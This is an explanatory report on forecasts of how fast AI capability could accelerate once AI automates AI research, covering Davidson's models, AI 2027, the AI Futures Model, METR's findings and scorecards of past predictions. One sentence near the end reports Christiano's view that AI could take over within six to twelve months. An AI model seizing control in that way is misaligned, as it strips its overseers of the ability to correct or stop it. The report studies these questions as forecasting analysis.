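In 2023, Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

Davidson guessed that the second AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, then simulated how quickly developers would reach that amount. In the simulation, better AI attracts more investment, which buys more chips, and it also takes over a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. The median estimate was about three years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

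The result depends most on the 10,000-fold gap. Covering it in three years requires effective compute to grow about 21-fold a year on average. At that pace, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and a million-fold gap would take four and a half years. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, because neither AI existed.

If effective compute kept growing 8.6-fold a year, as the steeper ECI slope implies, it would cover the gap in about 4.3 years without any acceleration from AI doing AI research. A take-off lasting a few years therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, as long as developers can keep up their recent pace.

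With Davidson's preferred settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updated versions of the model predict AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is evidence against his 2040 date, but the three-year gap remains untested because nobody has established when AI could first do 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

### Davidson and Houlden's software-only forecast

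Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started later in the process, when AI can already do all AI research, and held the stock of chips fixed. Their calculation needs four main inputs:

- how much faster software progress becomes when a company first deploys such AI;
- the returns to research effort, r;
- how much duplicated work reduces the value of extra AI researchers;
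- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

A simplified calculation shows how the first two interact. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every eight months, β is 1 and the limits are far away. If automation makes research eight times faster at first, the next doubling takes one month. A million-fold improvement takes about 20 doublings:

| Returns to research (r) | Research 2 times faster at first | Research 8 times faster at first |
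|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.0 | 6.7 years | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 7 months |

All three values of r are well within the published estimates, yet the answers run from seven months to 34 years. Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of inputs at random and estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

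Davidson and Houlden quote Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain might produce. A company with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million much more capable AIs, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

The limit on software efficiency is the least certain input. Davidson interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain and asked others to review the results. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, but it would also add cases in which software soon reaches its limit. Davidson and his co-author call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in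 its specific numbers.

The form of the research equation also matters. In it, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the equation economists happened to choose. If the rate of improvement were A × log(A) instead, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never become infinite. It would still be very fast over a short period. An AI that started at 10 on this curve would reach about 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two.

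### How AI 2027 turned years into months

In the best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which an American company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

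The forecast behind the story used a simple rule for each step from one milestone to the next:

calendar time = time people would need without AI / research multiplier

A superhuman coder gives a company the equivalent of 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research better than the best people. A commenter on Interconnects, a blog about AI research, estimates that people would need about five years to get from the first to the second.

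In the forecast, the superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5, so a company makes five months of algorithmic progress in one month. At that rate, the five years shrink to 12 months. But the AI keeps improving along the way, and its multiplier reaches 25 by the time it is a superhuman researcher. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each tenth of the way, the step takes about six months. Later steps use larger multipliers, so decades of human research fit into the rest of the year.

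The multipliers were judgements about how AI would change a laboratory's work, since no laboratory had such an AI. They assumed that coders who work 30 times as fast would speed up AI research fivefold. Under the formula for the drug programme, making one part of a process 30 times faster speeds up the whole fivefold only if that part took up 83 percent of the time, and coding never took up that much of AI research. To justify the multiplier, fast coders would also have to save a lot of compute, for example by catching mistakes before an experiment runs or by making it run more efficiently.

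### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario. The group's *AI Futures Model* replaced the old calculation in December 2025. With every input set to a mid-range value, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug had also inflated the early speed-ups. Counting compute for experiments added about a year, slower projected growth in chips and staff added another, and updated estimates of the other inputs added the last. Diminishing returns and scarce compute are the objections sceptics raise most often, and including them delayed the forecast by years but did not make it a slow one.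 In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, still gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated coding.

The new model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, which the group calls research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The speed of the last stage depends mainly on how fast research taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings got shorter instead.

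Forecasts of when coding will be automated depend heavily on how METR's time horizons grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 inputs, and that one of them, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed that the doublings never get easier, his own date moved five years later, to 2034.

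The reason to expect easier doublings is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Cotra's more concrete reason is that long projects are often collections of shorter ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide a year's work among the rest. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

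In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to avoid this dependence by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how quickly the gain above normal speed doubles. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work at nine times normal speed after two years. This measure is closer to what the model needs, but the data come largely from staff reports.

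### How a slow forecast works

Forecasts of slower growth often start from the same trends but assume they won't continue at the same pace. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, argued in April 2025 that AI was probably about two decades from doing all the work people can do remotely. He doubted that better software could keep progress accelerating without more chips, and he expected AI to need much more compute and data before it could work independently for long periods.

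Revenue projections show how such assumptions can turn years into decades. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. At twofold growth, the same 5,000-fold increase would take 12 years instead of six, and at 1.5-fold growth it would take 21. A slower forecast therefore only requires AI's growth to become more like that of other successful industries, not to stop altogether.

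So far the growth has not slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. But nearly every fast-growing industry has slowed long before it made up most of the economy, so one more year of rapid growth is only modest evidence against Erdil's view.

### Forecasts of capability

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what happened. Some of the forecasts are Todd's own, from a panel he joined in August 2025. Others come from other panel members, including superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

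| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the panel: time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
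| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd expected more progress than most of the panel on the two benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. The misses share a cause, so they count as fewer separate errors than the table lists. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster pace that began with reasoning models would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did that would have been too low on nearly every benchmark. The same forecasters mostly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right.

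Cotra's forecast is harder to score. In January 2026, she predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, probably between 15 and 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours looks much closer to her January forecast, but METR had switched to a harder set of tasks by then, so the comparison doesn't show that her revision was a mistake.

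Greenblatt has underestimated AI on some measures and may have overestimated it on ordinary work. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought horizons were shorter than on METR's tasks by a factor of two or three. Naam's later comparison with OpenAI's records gave a factor of 33, though his method was different.

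Few people have forecast an acceleration directly. In an August 2025 METR survey, the groups surveyed put the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029 at between 8 and 20 percent. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes those figures look low, but it measured capability at only one company, and the deadline is more than two years away.

### How AI 2027 has fared

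In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the take-off they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65 percent average combines widely differing results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up of AI research, the quantity that matters most for take-off, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Most of the 65 percent came from measures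 such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

Nine months later, the same group judged that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have suddenly become far more useful for research in 2026, or the reversal may come from a change of measure, because the February figure was the forecasters' own estimate and the November one relied on METR's. Probably both contributed. The scenario has been least accurate about ordinary work. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, it implied time horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI recorded for its own staff's tasks.

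Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast in 2021, a story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up well, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then develop into agents. Its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. A good record of predicting AI capability may therefore be little evidence that a forecaster can predict how quickly the world will react to it.

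### Predictions of a plateau or a sudden take-off

People who predicted that progress would soon stall have mostly been wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. When former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Even Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because reinforcement learning would soon take up most training compute. That period has not ended, but there was no sign of a slowdown in 2026.

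Other sceptics have rejected fast forecasts without making a testable one of their own. *My AI predictions for 2027*, a 2025 post, says its writer looks forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 about how wrong such forecasts were. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the whole team also expected the main milestones to come later than 2027, and asked by what date the writer thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder.

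Fewer predictions of sudden take-off can be checked, because few people gave dates that have already passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Like Good, he was wrong about the date, which leaves the speed of take-off untested.

AI companies have been too optimistic, but less so than many people assume. Todd finds that what their leaders expected in six months has usually taken between six and 18 months. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued this was unlikely. AI already meets part of the description, since it can prove previously unproved theorems. But in Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the standard for any of its staff's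 tasks, which suggests that the rest is more than a few months away.

### The November 2026 update

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues said on 10 November that they all thought such a researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

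The forecasters had not expected a result like METR's. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, fewer than 4 percent of simulations had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

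Discarding every simulation that doesn't match METR's measurement is reasonable if the measurement is accurate, but METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible for the whole acceleration. Suppose METR had a 90 percent chance of reporting a figure this high if AI really had such a large effect, and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. If the large effect had a prior probability of 4 percent, the report would raise it to only about 27 percent. This example shows why the fastest simulations deserve less than full weight. It doesn't estimate the true probability, because the forecasters had other evidence and their old model may have been wrong. The simpler extrapolations aren't independent checks, since several use Anthropic's own data.

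Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he examines an extrapolation that relies on staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which reached 12-fold in an informal poll at Anthropic. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the latest model instead of an older one. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold in their work.

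Tadepalli's stronger objection is that METR's report, which covers only the automation of AI research, is no evidence that AI that excels at AI research will quickly come to excel at everything. An automated researcher might still need data from fields where answers are slow to arrive or hard to judge. He also notes that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up, though the company has reported no comparable acceleration. This is hard to explain if AI's help with research now determines which company leads.

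Others have moved towards the fast forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The most striking change is from Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress in 2018, who now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause. This may be consistent with his old view, since "slow" in his sense could still be very fast.

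### Wrong dates and wrong curves

A forecaster can be right about the date of a milestone and still be wrong about what follows. Suppose one person expects time horizons to keep doubling every six months, while another expects the first doubling to take eight months and each later one to take 10 percent less time than the one before. The first eight doublings take 48 months on the first forecast and 46 on the second, but the next eight take 48 months on the first and only 20 on the second.

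If the eighth doubling then came after 30 months, both would have been far too slow, and the error would not show which curve was right. Most of the misses in Todd's table are of this kind. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress on benchmarks, but weak evidence that the pace will keep rising. Davidson made the same distinction after METR's report, so he changed his dates much more than his view of an explosion.

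The same caution applies to forecasts whose dates turn out to be too early. If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, the date in the November update will have been wrong, but an explosion could still follow whenever one arrives. The curve can't be tested directly until AI does nearly all AI research. To confirm it, progress would then have to keep getting faster for several generations of models without faster growth in compute. If a company's research became three times as fast and stayed at that speed, the company would have reached the milestone the forecasters predicted without the explosion they expected to follow.
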